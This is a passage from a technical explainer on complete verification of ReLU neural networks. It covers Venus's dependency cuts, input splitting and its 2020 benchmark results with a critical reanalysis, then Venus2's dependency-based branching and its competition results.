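In the first section, the solver needed seven nodes when it split h1 before h2 and kept its original constants, and it still needs seven with x1 restricted. Adding the dependency reduces this to five, because setting a1 = 0 then also sets a2 = 0, which closes that branch immediately.

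The test narrowly fails on the original range, where x1 can be 0, because both pre-activations are 0 at x1 = x2 = 0. The conditions in the table require strictly positive or negative values.

### Chains across several layers

Venus does not compare neurons that are two or more layers apart. Botoeva and colleagues state that any pattern satisfying all the dependencies between consecutive layers also satisfies those between more distant ones. A neuron can influence a distant layer only through the layers in between, so dependencies can form chains. If j off forces a neuron m in the next layer off, and m off forces k on in the layer after that, then j off forces k on. As linear constraints, the two links are

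aₘ ≤ aⱼ and 1 − aₖ ≤ aₘ.

Adding them gives 1 − aₖ ≤ aⱼ, which is the constraint for the whole chain. A separate cut for j and k would therefore not tighten even the LP relaxation.

However, not every distant dependency is such a chain. An off neuron may narrow the range of a middle neuron without deciding its state, and the narrower range may be enough to decide a neuron further on. Let two first-layer neurons have the pre-activations v and w, each between −1 and 1. A neuron m in the second layer has the pre-activation

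2·ReLU(v) + ReLU(w) − 0.5,

which lies between −0.5 and 2.5. A third-layer neuron k subtracts 1 from the output of m, so its pre-activation lies between −1 and 1.5. If v is off, m can still be anything from −0.5 to 0.5 and remains unstable. But its output is now at most 0.5, so the pre-activation of k is at most −0.5 and k is off. The only dependency between consecutive layers here is that m off forces k off. The pattern with v off and both m and k on satisfies it, although no input can produce that pattern.

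The general statement is therefore too strong, and Venus can miss such dependencies. Missing one only makes verification slower, because the solver can still rule out the pattern by branching.

### A cut that carries its own assumptions

Few dependencies exist before the search begins. In a layer of several hundred neurons, most unstable neurons contribute only a small part of the next neuron's range, so turning one off seldom moves a bound past 0. As the search fixes more neurons, the ranges shrink and each remaining unstable neuron accounts for a larger share of them, so Botoeva and colleagues look for dependencies during the search rather than once at the start.

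The example continues with x1 between 0.2 and 1 and a next-layer neuron whose pre-activation is s = r1 + r2 − 0.5. Since r1 is at most 2 and r2 at most 0.8, s lies between −0.5 and 2.3. Turning off only h1 lowers the upper bound of s to 0.3, and turning off only h2 lowers it to 1.5. Both bounds are positive, so the tests find no dependency. Once the solver has fixed h2 off, the upper bound is 1.5, and subtracting the 2 that h1 can contribute gives −0.5. Within this branch, turning h1 off therefore forces the new neuron off.

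The obvious cut, aₛ ≤ a1, relies on h2 being off, which the solver has assumed only in this branch. Gurobi does not accept cuts limited to one branch. A member of its support staff explains in the forum thread *Cut callback* that a user's cuts have to be valid for the whole problem. Venus therefore writes the assumption into the cut:

aₛ ≤ a1 + a2.

In the branch where a2 = 0, the cut becomes aₛ ≤ a1, which is the dependency. Where a2 = 1, the right-hand side is at least 1, and since aₛ is at most 1, the cut excludes nothing.

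The general cut for "j off forces k on" works the same way:

1 − aₖ ≤ aⱼ + (sum of aᵢ over the neurons fixed off) + (sum of 1 − aᵢ over the neurons fixed on).

If all the fixed neurons keep their states, both sums are 0, and the cut requires aₖ = 1 when aⱼ = 0. If any fixed neuron changes state, the right-hand side increases by at least 1, and the cut is satisfied for any states of j and k. For a dependency that forces k off, the left-hand side is aₖ, and for one that starts from j on, 1 − aⱼ replaces aⱼ on the right.

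Each neuron the solver has already fixed halves the share of activation patterns that a cut excludes. A dependency found before any branching excludes a quarter of all patterns, while one found after the solver has fixed ten neurons excludes a quarter of that branch, or one in 4,096 of all patterns. Searching deeper in the tree finds more dependencies, but each excludes fewer patterns.

### What a cut does before the solver branches

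Recomputing the bounds after a split would also show which neurons the split has fixed as active or inactive. A cut can help earlier, because it applies while the 0/1 variables are still fractional.

The dependency between h2 and o in the original example gives the cut a2 + aₒ ≥ 1. The relaxation's lowest point for o was x1 = x2 = 0 with r1 = 0, r2 = 2/3 and a2 = 2/3, which makes o = −2/3. Without the cut, and with the interval bounds of −1 and 2, the relaxation lets the neuron of o output as much as 2/9 at this point. The cut requires aₒ ≥ 1/3, and the big-M inequality then limits the output to

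−2/3 + 1 − 1/3 = 0,

which is the correct value of ReLU(−2/3).

This point is still in the relaxation, so the lower bound of −2/3 on o does not change. The cut also doesn't help if r1 and r2 are both 0 at the same input. The relaxation then still allows a large a2 and an output of 2/3 from the neuron of o, although the neuron's true output is 0.

### When two cuts contradict each other

The tests for consecutive layers treat a pre-activation of exactly 0 as both on and off. This is usually harmless, because the ReLU outputs 0 either way and its 0/1 variable can take either value. But two dependencies can require opposite values for that variable.

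The example contains such a pair. The first test shows that h2 off forces the neuron of o on. The second test shows that h1 off forces it off, because the upper bound of o falls from 2 to 2 − (1)(2) = 0. The corresponding cuts are

1 − aₒ ≤ a2 and aₒ ≤ a1,

and adding them gives a1 + a2 ≥ 1. This forbids turning both hidden neurons off, although both are off at x1 = 0.5 and x2 = −0.8, where o is exactly 0. Together the cuts remove a whole region of real inputs, and the solver would miss any counterexample there. Gurobi's *Modifying Solver Behavior*, the manual page on changing how the solver works, warns that a cut that removes a feasible solution is likely to lead to an incorrect answer.

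The remedy is to count 0 as only one state. If the second test required a value strictly below 0, the second cut would disappear and the first would remain valid. The conflict also arises only when a pre-activation is exactly 0 throughout a region, as in a neuron with no constant term whose inputs are all off. Training rarely produces a constant of exactly 0, so the problem should be rare in networks with constant terms. It is more plausible in hand-made examples and in networks designed without them.

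### Inside the callback

Gurobi lets a program run its own code at certain moments of the search, through what programmers call a callback. When Venus uses one to analyse dependencies, it takes these steps:

1. Read which 0/1 variables currently have the value 0 or 1.
2. Set the output range of every neuron that is off to exactly 0, and recompute the bounds of the neurons that are still undecided.
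3. Apply the tests to every pair of unstable neurons in the same layer or in consecutive layers.
4. Write each dependency as a cut that includes the values read in step 1, and add it to the program.

Neurons that are on need no change in step 2 because their outputs still range from 0 to u. The cuts would also be valid if a variable were 0 in the relaxed solution without the solver having branched on it, because each cut includes all the conditions it depends on.

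Adding a cut does not guarantee that the solver will use it. Gurobi simplifies a program before solving it, and some simplifications can make a cut impossible to translate into the new form. Gurobi then ignores the cut without warning. Users can prevent this by changing a setting that switches those simplifications off.

Botoeva and colleagues give the running time of one analysis as O(k·s²) for a network with k layers of at most s neurons, based on the number of neuron pairs. A network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons has about 524,000 pairs within and between the layers, although Venus compares only the neurons that are unstable at that moment. The formula gives the full running time if each comparison takes a fixed time, as it does for neurons in consecutive layers, where the test is one subtraction. Comparing two neurons in the same layer takes longer because the test goes through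 all their weights.

*Towards Scalable Complete Verification of Relu Neural Networks via Dependency-based Branching* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2021) gives a much higher complexity for the same analysis. Identifying a single dependency takes O(s²), which brings the total to O(k·s⁴). Both formulas describe worst cases, so the actual amount of computation has to be measured.

### How often to look for dependencies

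Running the analysis at every callback would take Venus too much time. Botoeva and colleagues measured Venus's average running time on 100 MNIST images at different analysis frequencies. Venus was fastest when it ran the analysis about once in every 4,000 to 7,000 callbacks (a fraction between 0.00014 and 0.00025).

At this rate, a search with a few thousand callbacks includes about one analysis on average, and an easy query may finish without any. The range comes from one network on one computer, so it is a sensible starting point rather than a general rule. Each analysis would take less computation on a network with fewer neurons per layer, which might justify running it more often.

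The analysis takes time, and every cut also adds a row to the linear programs that the solver must then solve. Gurobi advises users to add cuts sparingly because they can considerably slow the processing of each node. Botoeva and colleagues give the same reason for adding cuts in only a fraction of callbacks. Venus also adds cuts from *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, which Anderson and colleagues published at a conference in 2019. These cuts tighten the relaxation of single neurons, and they too take up solving time. In the tests described in the next section, dependency cuts reduced the average solving time on MNIST.

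Venus also cannot control how the solver uses a cut. A cut may show that one neuron's state determines those of several others, but Gurobi still chooses which neuron to split next. Kouvaros and Lomuscio identify this as a weakness of the 2020 method, and their own method uses dependencies to choose the neuron. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), the organisers' report, describes a version of Venus that uses dependencies both as cuts and to choose which neuron to split.

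### When better bounds make a dependency unnecessary

The tests rely on bounds that are quick to compute, and some of the dependencies they find result from loose bounds. In the two-input example, the neuron of o must be on when h2 is off. But with the exact lower bound of 0, this neuron is stable, so the encoding would need neither aₒ nor the cut.

A tool can therefore spend its time tightening bounds, as MIPVerify does, or finding dependencies between neurons that are still unstable. The tighter bound helps more in this example because it removes a 0/1 variable, while the cut only links two of them. Tighter bounds can also reveal new dependencies. If the upper bound on s in the earlier example had been 1.9 instead of 2.3, h1 being off would have forced s's neuron off regardless of h2.

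The two approaches can also be combined. In *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, Davis and Wu (2026) fix a neuron first on and then off, and compute bounds for all the other neurons in both cases. Every input belongs to one of the two cases, so the smaller of the two lower bounds and the larger of the two upper bounds are always valid. With h2 off, the lower bound of o is 0. With h2 on, o is at least 2·x1, as in the first section, so it cannot be negative either. The neuron of o is therefore on in both cases, which proves it stable. This proof requires a method that keeps the formula for h2, because plain interval arithmetic uses only the range of h2 and would still give o a lower bound of −1 with h2 on.

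### The same relation in later verifiers

Davis and Wu record the relations they find in an implication graph, whose edges are dependencies as Botoeva and colleagues define them. They fix the state of one neuron at a time and note which other neurons become stable under the new bounds, rather than comparing neurons in pairs. This takes two rounds of bound computation per unstable neuron and covers all later layers at once. It would find the dependency of k on v in the three-layer example, which cannot be derived by chaining dependencies between consecutive layers.

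They also avoid long lists of assumptions. After the initial search for dependencies, they search again only when no branching decision is in force and the verifier has proved more neurons stable since the last search. Every relation they find therefore holds for the whole problem. Venus instead searches inside branches, where dependencies are more common, and accepts weaker cuts.

An implication graph can also shorten existing cuts. The cut aₛ ≤ a1 + a2 forbids any pattern in which h1 and h2 are off and the neuron of s is on. When x1 is between 0.2 and 1, h2 must be off whenever h1 is off, so the cut doesn't need the a2 term. The shorter cut, aₛ ≤ a1, excludes twice as many patterns.

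Davis and Wu added these techniques to two verifiers. On an MNIST benchmark, Marabou proved 137 properties within 20 minutes, up from 102. Computing the bounds for the graph took 19% of the total time there, mostly because of a few slow queries. The gain was smaller for α,β-CROWN, which proved 414 properties instead of 405 across four image benchmarks. Davis and Wu switched all the techniques on or off together in these comparisons, so the results do not isolate the contribution of the dependencies.

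Other verifiers obtain cuts without looking for dependencies between pairs of neurons. In *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) run a mixed-integer solver with branching switched off, only to collect the general-purpose cuts it produces, and then use them in a faster verifier that computes bounds on graphics processors. They say these cuts capture relations within and between layers that a separate relaxation of each neuron misses. A dependency cut contains only 0/1 variables, whereas these cuts can also contain pre-activations and outputs from any layer.

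Large networks get little from this method, because the solver may not return any cuts before time runs out. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, therefore derive cuts from branches that the verifier has already finished. If it proves the property in the branch where neurons 1 and 3 are both off, it can add

a1 + a3 ≥ 1

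and skip that combination everywhere else.

The cuts of Zhou and colleagues have the same form as dependency cuts but a different justification. A dependency excludes patterns that no allowed input can produce. It depends only on the network and the set of inputs, so a verifier could reuse it when comparing the correct label with another rival. The cuts of Zhou and colleagues can exclude patterns that allowed inputs do produce, because the verifier has proved that none of those inputs is a counterexample to the property it was checking. They are valid only for that property.

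## Venus: input splitting and the measured results

Dependency cuts work inside Gurobi's search, but Venus can also simplify a query before the search starts. It can divide the allowed inputs into smaller boxes, compute bounds for each box and give Gurobi one program per box. Botoeva and colleagues tested Venus on controllers with 5 inputs and on image classifiers with 784 and 3,072 inputs. For the controllers, they turned off the dependency cuts and relied on splitting. On the MNIST classifier, the cuts helped, but splitting mostly added time.

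### Bounds written as formulas

Venus computes the constants l and u with symbolic intervals, which bound each neuron by linear formulas in the network's inputs. Xiao and colleagues used the same idea in training, for neurons that are always on. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the verifier ReluVal, gives an example with inputs x between 4 and 6 and y between 1 and 5. Two hidden neurons have the pre-activations 2x + 3y and x + y, and the network's output is the first neuron's output minus the second's. Interval arithmetic places this output between 0 and 22, but subtracting the formulas gives x + 2y, which lies between 6 and 16.

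An unstable neuron has no single formula, so Venus uses a method from Neurify, ReluVal's successor. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) describes the method. Like Fast-Lin, it encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines, which give one formula for the lower bound and one for the upper. On an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons, the method cut the average width of the output ranges from 1,271 to 624.

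The formulas do not always help. In the two-input example from the first section, they give

o ≥ x1 + x2/3 − 2/3,

which can be as low as −1 (at x1 = 0 and x2 = −1). Interval arithmetic gives the same bound.

### Choosing which input to halve

Halving the range of an input tightens the bounds in both halves. In the ReluVal example, halving the range of y and applying plain interval arithmetic gives output bounds of 2 to 16 in one half and 6 to 20 in the other. For a MILP-based tool, the main benefit is that some unstable neurons become stable and no longer need 0/1 variables.

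Venus finds the best input by trying them all. For each one, it halves the range, computes the bounds of every neuron in both halves and averages the two shares of stable neurons. It then splits the input with the highest average. The two-input example, with x1 between 0 and 1 and x2 between −1 and 1, starts with both hidden neurons unstable:

| Half | Range of h1 = x1 + x2 | Range of h2 = x2 − x1 | Stable neurons |
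|---|---|---|---|
| x1 from 0 to 0.5 | −1 to 1.5 | −1.5 to 1 | none |
| x1 from 0.5 to 1 | −0.5 to 2 | −2 to 0.5 | none |
| x2 from −1 to 0 | −1 to 1 | −2 to 0 | h2, always off |
| x2 from 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | −1 to 1 | h1, always on |

Venus splits x2 because doing so stabilises one of the two neurons in each half, whereas splitting x1 stabilises neither. In the half where h2 is off, o equals r1 and cannot be negative, so Gurobi needs no branching. In the other half, the relaxation still allows o = −1/2, so Gurobi has to split h2. The two halves take four search nodes in total, one more than the best search without input splitting.

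Counting stable neurons gives every neuron equal weight, although some barely affect the property being verified. ReluVal uses gradients to estimate which input most influences the output, then halves the range of that input. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* describes a rule that chooses a split by comparing quickly computed lower bounds on the output.

All these methods cut the box parallel to its sides. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) allows cuts in any direction. In the two-input example, a cut along the line x1 = x2 would separate the inputs that turn h2 on from those that turn it off, which no cut parallel to the sides can do.

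### Deciding when to stop

Each split replaces one program with two easier ones, and at some point it is better to leave the rest to Gurobi. Venus decides this with a score. Let r(P) be the share of stable neurons in the original problem P, and r(p) the share in a subproblem p at depth d, where the original problem has depth 1. The score is

(r(p) − r(P)) / d^(1/m).

Newly stable neurons raise the score through the numerator, and depth lowers it through the denominator. Increasing the setting m weakens the effect of depth. Venus splits a subproblem only if its two halves have a higher average score than the subproblem itself.

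The original problem has a score of 0, so any increase in average stability is enough for the first split. If this split raises the share of stable neurons from 30% to 40%, a gain of 10 points, the next split has to raise the gain to at least 11.1 points with m = 4, or 10.2 points with m = 20. In the two-input example, splitting either half again would not stabilise more neurons on average, so Venus stops after the first split.

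However, the score may not stop the splitting. If each split stabilises about as many additional neurons as the one before, the gain grows faster than the penalty for any m of 1 or more. Venus therefore also stops splitting, regardless of the score, once the share of stable neurons exceeds a chosen cutoff.

### Five inputs and 784

Botoeva and colleagues used m = 20 and a cutoff of 70% for ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to steer to avoid collisions. For the image classifiers, they used m = 4 and a cutoff of 40% to discourage splitting.

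An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and 5 inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both aircraft. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024) quote a typical specification in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*: when the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" must not exceed 1,500. Halving all five input ranges once gives 32 boxes, which a computer can easily process, whereas halving every pixel range of an MNIST image once would give 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, a number with 237 digits.

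Halving the ranges of only a few pixels would achieve little per split. If a first-layer neuron has weights of equal size and inputs with equally wide ranges, halving one of 5 inputs narrows its pre-activation range by 10%. Halving one of 784 narrows it by less than 0.1%, which will seldom stabilise any neuron. Choosing which input to split also takes longer, because Venus computes bounds for both halves of every input. Each split therefore needs 10 bound computations for ACAS Xu and 1,568 for MNIST.

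For this reason, most later tools for image classifiers split ReLUs instead, as *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) notes. Input splitting has one advantage when there are few inputs, because a narrower input range tightens the bounds in every layer, while fixing a ReLU does not so easily tighten those in earlier layers.

### Splitters, workers and ideal cuts

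Venus is a Python program that calls Gurobi 8.1. Processes called splitters divide the inputs and put the resulting subproblems in a queue. Other processes, called workers, take subproblems from the queue, encode them as MILPs and run Gurobi together with the dependency analyser. The subproblems are independent, so several workers can run at once. If Gurobi finds a solution to any subproblem, that solution is a counterexample and Venus stops. The property holds only if every subproblem has no solution.

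The workers also add the "ideal" cuts from *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*. A neuron with n inputs has 2ⁿ of these cuts, one for each subset of its inputs, and together they give the tightest possible relaxation of that neuron. The big-M encoding contains only the two for the empty and full subsets. Adding all the cuts is impractical, so the solver starts with the big-M encoding and the workers add others during the search. A single pass over a neuron's inputs finds the cut that the current relaxed solution violates most.

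On a small MNIST network, these cuts reduced the average solving time per query to 174 seconds, from 1,233 seconds with the big-M encoding and Gurobi's own cuts. On a larger network, they improved the bound at the root by 15% in about 8 seconds, while Gurobi's own cuts improved it by 18% but took ten minutes.

Later work reduced the computation needed to use the same relaxation. *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks* (Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues, 2021) divides a neuron's inputs into groups, which gives encodings between big-M and the ideal one in size and tightness. Two of the Venus developers, Kronqvist and Misener, worked on it. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (2021) presents specialised solvers for the relaxation and reports large gains in complete verification over the original way of adding the cuts.

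### The 2020 tests

Botoeva and colleagues compared Venus with three other complete verifiers. NSVerify is the same group's earlier MILP tool, Marabou is the successor to Reluplex, and Neurify alternates between computing symbolic bounds and splitting hidden neurons. All ran on a four-core Intel i7-7700K desktop with 16 GB of memory. The time limit was one hour per query and 24 hours per set of queries.

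The MNIST network had two hidden layers of 512 neurons, and the queries asked about robustness around 100 random images at ε = 0.05. The CIFAR-10 network had hidden layers of 1,024, 512 and 512 neurons, with 100 images at ε = 0.01. For ACAS Xu there were 172 queries from ten specifications. (The paper says that each specification was tested on all 45 networks, but that would make 450 queries.)

| Tool | MNIST: decided of 100 | Total (s) | CIFAR-10: decided of 100 | Total (s) | ACAS Xu: decided of 172 | Total (s) |
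|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venus | 100 | 5,953 | 100 | 857 | 170 | 19,643 |
| NSVerify | 95 | 26,907 | 100 | 6,899 | 6 | 86,400 |
| Neurify | 65 | 126,007 | 76 | 87,178 | 167 | 23,629 |
| Marabou | 0 | 86,400 | 0 | 86,400 | 156 | 140,917 |

Venus decided the most queries on MNIST and ACAS Xu, tied with NSVerify on CIFAR-10, and had the lowest total time on all three. It was the only tool that did well on both the image networks and ACAS Xu. NSVerify decided almost all the image queries but very few of the ACAS Xu ones, and Marabou did the reverse.

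The total times are limited as a measure of speed because they include time added for failures. Neurify ran out of memory on 35 MNIST images, and Botoeva and colleagues counted each as a full hour. Those hours add up to 126,000 seconds, which is all of Neurify's total except the roughly 7 seconds it took to decide the other 65 images. Almost all of Venus's reported 21-fold speed advantage over Neurify on MNIST therefore comes from the time added for memory failures.

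Botoeva and colleagues also give average times for the queries that the three best tools on each benchmark all decided:

| Tool | MNIST (s) | CIFAR-10 (s) | ACAS Xu (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venus | 9.10 | 7.36 | 36.36 |
| Neurify | 0.11 | 10.24 | 16.81 |
| NSVerify | 39.9 | 45.53 | – |
| Marabou | – | – | 498.3 |

On these queries, Neurify was about 80 times as fast as Venus on MNIST and twice as fast on ACAS Xu. It was also the fastest at finding counterexamples. But the comparison leaves out the harder queries. Its 63 MNIST images took Venus less than ten minutes in total, while the other 37 took an hour and a half.

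More memory would probably have helped Neurify, but perhaps not enough to catch up. Wang and colleagues had tested Neurify on a computer with 256 GB of memory, using an MNIST network with the same layer sizes and the same one-hour limit. It decided 363 of 500 queries and timed out on the other 137. The weights and radii differed, so the result is only a rough guide.

The 24-hour limit makes some of the lowest scores hard to interpret. Each failure takes an hour, so 24 failures use up the whole limit. If the queries ran one after another, Marabou attempted only about 24 of the 100 images in each set. NSVerify attempted about 30 of the 172 ACAS Xu queries, so the 6 it decided may be a fifth of those it tried. The limit cannot have applied uniformly, since Marabou's total for ACAS Xu is 39 hours.

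### Which technique produced the gains

An ablation study on the 100 MNIST images measured the techniques separately. The last column is the average over the 97 images that every version decided.

| Techniques switched on | Decided | Total (s) | Average on 97 images (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain big-M) | 98 | 13,555 | 38.15 |
| Splitting | 98 | 11,410 | 42.58 |
| Ideal cuts | 100 | 6,778 | 36.02 |
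| Splitting and ideal cuts | 100 | 8,278 | 36.75 |
| Dependencies between layers | 99 | 8,561 | 30.06 |
| Dependencies within a layer | 98 | 10,427 | 33.03 |
| Both kinds of dependency | 98 | 9,729 | 25.81 |
| Everything | 100 | 5,953 | 26.52 |

The two kinds of cut help with different images. Dependency cuts reduce the average time on the 97 easier images by about a third, from 38 to 26 seconds, but leave two images undecided. Ideal cuts reduce that average by only 6% but decide all 100 images. Nearly all the time they save is on the three hardest images, two of which take the plain encoding a full hour each.

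Adding dependencies to the version of Venus with splitting and ideal cuts reduces the total time from 8,278 to 5,953 seconds, or by 28%, and the average on the 97 images by the same proportion. This gain is useful but much smaller than the factors of 4.5 and 21 by which Venus beat NSVerify and Neurify on MNIST.

Splitting slowed the solver on the 97 images, both alone and with ideal cuts. With ideal cuts, it also raised the total time by 22%. The score probably contributes to this, since it allows a first split for even the smallest gain in stability. The study did not test both kinds of cut without splitting, which might have been the fastest version.

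Botoeva and colleagues conclude that dependency and ideal cuts together beat either alone on every measure. The table does not quite support this, because the version with only dependency cuts has an average under 3% lower than the full tool's. That difference may be due to splitting or to chance. Chance probably also explains why the version with dependencies between layers decided 99 images and the version with both kinds decided 98.

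They also attribute the whole advantage over NSVerify on the image networks to the cuts. But even with all the listed techniques switched off, Venus took half as long as NSVerify on MNIST (13,555 seconds against 26,907). The cuts and splitting reduced the time by a further factor of 2.3. The initial halving probably comes from tighter constants. NSVerify uses a naive encoding whose constant only has to be large enough, according to *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey with its own implementations of the main methods. Venus instead has symbolic bounds for each neuron.

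Botoeva and colleagues credit input splitting for the success on ACAS Xu, which is plausible given the small number of inputs. The symbolic bounds and ideal cuts may also have contributed, since there is no ablation for ACAS Xu. Dependencies played no part, because they switched the dependency analyser off for those queries.

The Venus paper also cites the poor results of Neurify and Marabou on MNIST and CIFAR-10 as evidence that splitting inputs fails on images. This argument fails for Neurify, which splits hidden neurons instead. Wang and colleagues designed it that way because halving inputs, as ReluVal does, had failed on MNIST. The ablation study is better evidence, since it changes only the splitting.

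### The hardest perturbation radii

Botoeva and colleagues also varied the radius for the 100 MNIST images from 0.01 to 0.2. Venus averaged less than 90 seconds per image at every radius. If a timeout counts as an hour, at most two images could have timed out at each radius.

Verification was slowest at radii between 0.05 and 0.07. At a small radius, most neurons are stable and the relaxation is tight, so proofs are quick. At a large radius, the bounds are loose, but most images have counterexamples, and the solver can stop at the first one. At intermediate radii, the bounds are too loose for quick proofs, and counterexamples are rare or hard to find.

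Neurify shows the same pattern. On a convolutional MNIST network, it timed out on 12 of 100 images at a radius of 5, 90 at a radius of 10 and 45 at a radius of 25. These radii are presumably in steps of 1/255, which would put the one with the most timeouts at about 0.04. The hardest radius presumably differs between ordinary and robustly trained networks.

The main MNIST test used a radius of ε = 0.05, at the edge of the range where Venus is slowest, so this choice did not make the task easy. It may still have affected the ranking, because Neurify is particularly good at finding counterexamples and there would have been more of them at a larger radius.

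### Sample size, settings and a missing rival

Each image test used 100 images and a single network. A perfect score on 100 random images is compatible with a true success rate of about 97%, and the difference between Venus and NSVerify on MNIST is only five images. The differences in solving time are large enough to be convincing for these two networks. It is less clear whether they extend to other architectures, since neither network was convolutional.

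The settings also favoured Venus. Botoeva and colleagues chose m, the cutoff and the use of the dependency analyser separately for the controllers and the image networks, and chose how often to run the analyser by timing Venus on MNIST images. Marabou ran with its developers' published settings. For the image queries, Neurify ran on one thread, while Venus used two splitters and two workers. A user with a new kind of network would first have to find suitable settings, and the reported times do not include that work.

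The most important tool missing from the comparison is MIPVerify. Botoeva and colleagues cite it among the optimised MILP methods but did not run it, so the only other MILP-based tool they tested was NSVerify, which uses a simple encoding. The plain big-M version in the ablation study is a closer substitute for MIPVerify, but it lacks the bounds that MIPVerify computes with linear programs before solving.

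MIPVerify's bounds would have been practical to compute on the MNIST network. Interval arithmetic is already exact in the first hidden layer, so MIPVerify would need linear programs only for the unstable neurons among the 512 in the second layer and for the ten scores. Since tighter bounds can remove or reveal dependencies, the 28% gain could be smaller or larger with MIPVerify's bounds than with symbolic ones.

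## Branching on dependencies: the 2021 method

The 2020 version of Venus passes dependencies to Gurobi as cuts and leaves Gurobi to choose which neuron to split. Kouvaros and Lomuscio's 2021 paper, *Towards Scalable Complete Verification of Relu Neural Networks via Dependency-based Branching*, uses the dependencies to make that choice. Their tool, Venus2, looks for a neuron whose state determines the states of many others and splits it outside Gurobi. Each half of the split becomes a separate program that needs no 0/1 variables for the split neuron or the neurons it determines.

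### Choosing the neuron

Venus2 represents the dependencies as a graph. Every unstable neuron has two vertices, one for "on" and one for "off", and an arrow from one vertex to another means that the first state forces the second. A neuron's *dependency degree* is the number of vertices reachable from its "on" vertex, directly or through a chain of arrows, plus the number reachable from its "off" vertex. Venus2 splits the neuron with the highest degree.

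The example from the section on cuts, with x1 between 0.2 and 1, has two first-layer neurons, h1 and h2, and a second-layer neuron with the pre-activation s = r1 + r2 − 0.5. Suppose the second layer has another neuron, with the pre-activation

t = r1 − 2·r2 − 0.3,

which interval arithmetic places between −1.9 and 1.7. All four neurons are unstable, so the program starts with four 0/1 variables and 16 on/off patterns.

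The tests from 2020 find two dependencies. If h1 is off, h2 must be off, as before. If h1 is off, t must also be off, because r1 contributes up to 2 to the upper bound of t, and 1.7 − 2 is negative. It follows that h1 must be on whenever h2 or t is on.

| Neuron | Others fixed when it is off | Others fixed when it is on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | h2, t | none | 2 |
| h2 | none | h1 | 1 |
| s | none | none | 0 |
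| t | none | h1 | 1 |

Venus2 would therefore split h1. In the half where h1 is off, h2 and t are off too, so the split removes three of the four 0/1 variables. Recomputing the bounds with r1 = r2 = 0 then gives s = −0.5, which removes the last one and leaves an ordinary linear program. In the half where h1 is on, three variables remain. The two halves together have 1 + 8 = 9 patterns. Splitting s instead would leave eight patterns in each half, for a total of 16.

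Adding the two counts can favour lopsided splits. A neuron that fixes one other neuron in each half leaves exactly half of all activation patterns. A neuron that fixes a hundred others when off and none when on has a far higher degree but leaves slightly more than half. Such lopsided neurons are probably common, because the test for consecutive layers detects only what an earlier neuron forces when it is off. Venus2's degree also ignores the property being verified, since it counts fixed neurons whether or not they affect the competing scores. Neurify instead chooses neurons by their gradients, to tighten the output range.

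### Encoding the halves

When Venus2 splits on a neuron and sets it to "off", it fixes the output at 0 and adds the constraint that the pre-activation is at most 0. Without this constraint, the program would allow inputs that turn the neuron on while fixing its output at 0. Neurons that are off through a dependency don't need their own constraint, because the one on the split neuron already guarantees that their pre-activations are at most 0. If following the arrows from a state leads to both "on" and "off" for the same neuron, no input can produce that state, so Venus2 discards that half of the split without calling Gurobi.

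When a split sets a neuron to on, its output equals its pre-activation. The program also needs the constraint that the pre-activation is at least 0, which the paper's definition omits. Suppose h1 is set to on in the original two-input example. Without the constraint, r1 = −1 and r2 = 0 would be feasible at x1 = 0 and x2 = −1, which gives o = −1, a false counterexample to a property that holds. Giving every ReLU output a lower bound of 0 would have the same effect as the missing constraint, and the software may well do this.

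### When to start splitting and when to stop

Venus2 first gives Gurobi the whole problem and splits it only if Gurobi does not finish within a set number of search nodes. In that case, Venus2 starts again from the original problem. Kouvaros and Lomuscio set this threshold low for programs whose nodes take long to solve (500 for their six-layer MNIST network) and high for those with quick nodes (10,000 for the two-layer one).

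Splitting stops at the same fixed depth in every branch, however easy or hard the subproblems are. The method then passes the remaining subproblems to Gurobi, several at a time if the computer has enough cores. A depth of 4 gives at most 16 subproblems and a depth of 7 gives at most 128, although the paper's pseudocode, read literally, splits once more than the stated depth.

Building a new graph for every split is slow, so Venus2 normally makes several splits from one graph. When no neuron with dependencies remains, it recomputes the bounds with all the fixed states and builds a new graph. Until then, it may miss the neuron that now has the highest degree. In the example, fixing h1 as off also turns s off, but Venus2 detects this only when it recomputes the bounds.

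### Results on the competition networks

Kouvaros and Lomuscio tested Venus2 on the fully connected ReLU networks from the first neural network verification competition, held in 2020. These are the 45 ACAS Xu networks, with 186 queries, and three MNIST networks with two, four and six layers of 256 ReLUs. For each MNIST network they checked 25 correctly classified images at both ε = 0.02 and ε = 0.05, adding 150 queries. Each query had a 30-minute limit on a four-core desktop, and all the MILP-based tools used Gurobi 9.2.

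The MNIST columns give the number of queries decided, out of 25, at ε = 0.02 and then at ε = 0.05.

| Tool | ACAS Xu (of 186) | MNIST, 2 layers | MNIST, 4 layers | MNIST, 6 layers | Undecided | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venus2 | 186 | 25 / 25 | 25 / 25 | 25 / 25 | 0 | 96.6 |
| Nnenum | 186 | 25 / 25 | 24 / 6 | 21 / 6 | 43 | 237.0 |
| Venus | 184 | 25 / 25 | 24 / 3 | 9 / 3 | 63 | 376.0 |
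| Neurify | 179 | 23 / 20 | 23 / 1 | 18 / 1 | 71 | 417.3 |
| MIPVerify | 125 | 25 / 25 | 25 / 6 | 19 / 0 | 111 | 581.5 |
| Marabou | 149 | 24 / 7 | 21 / 0 | 7 / 0 | 128 | 727.6 |
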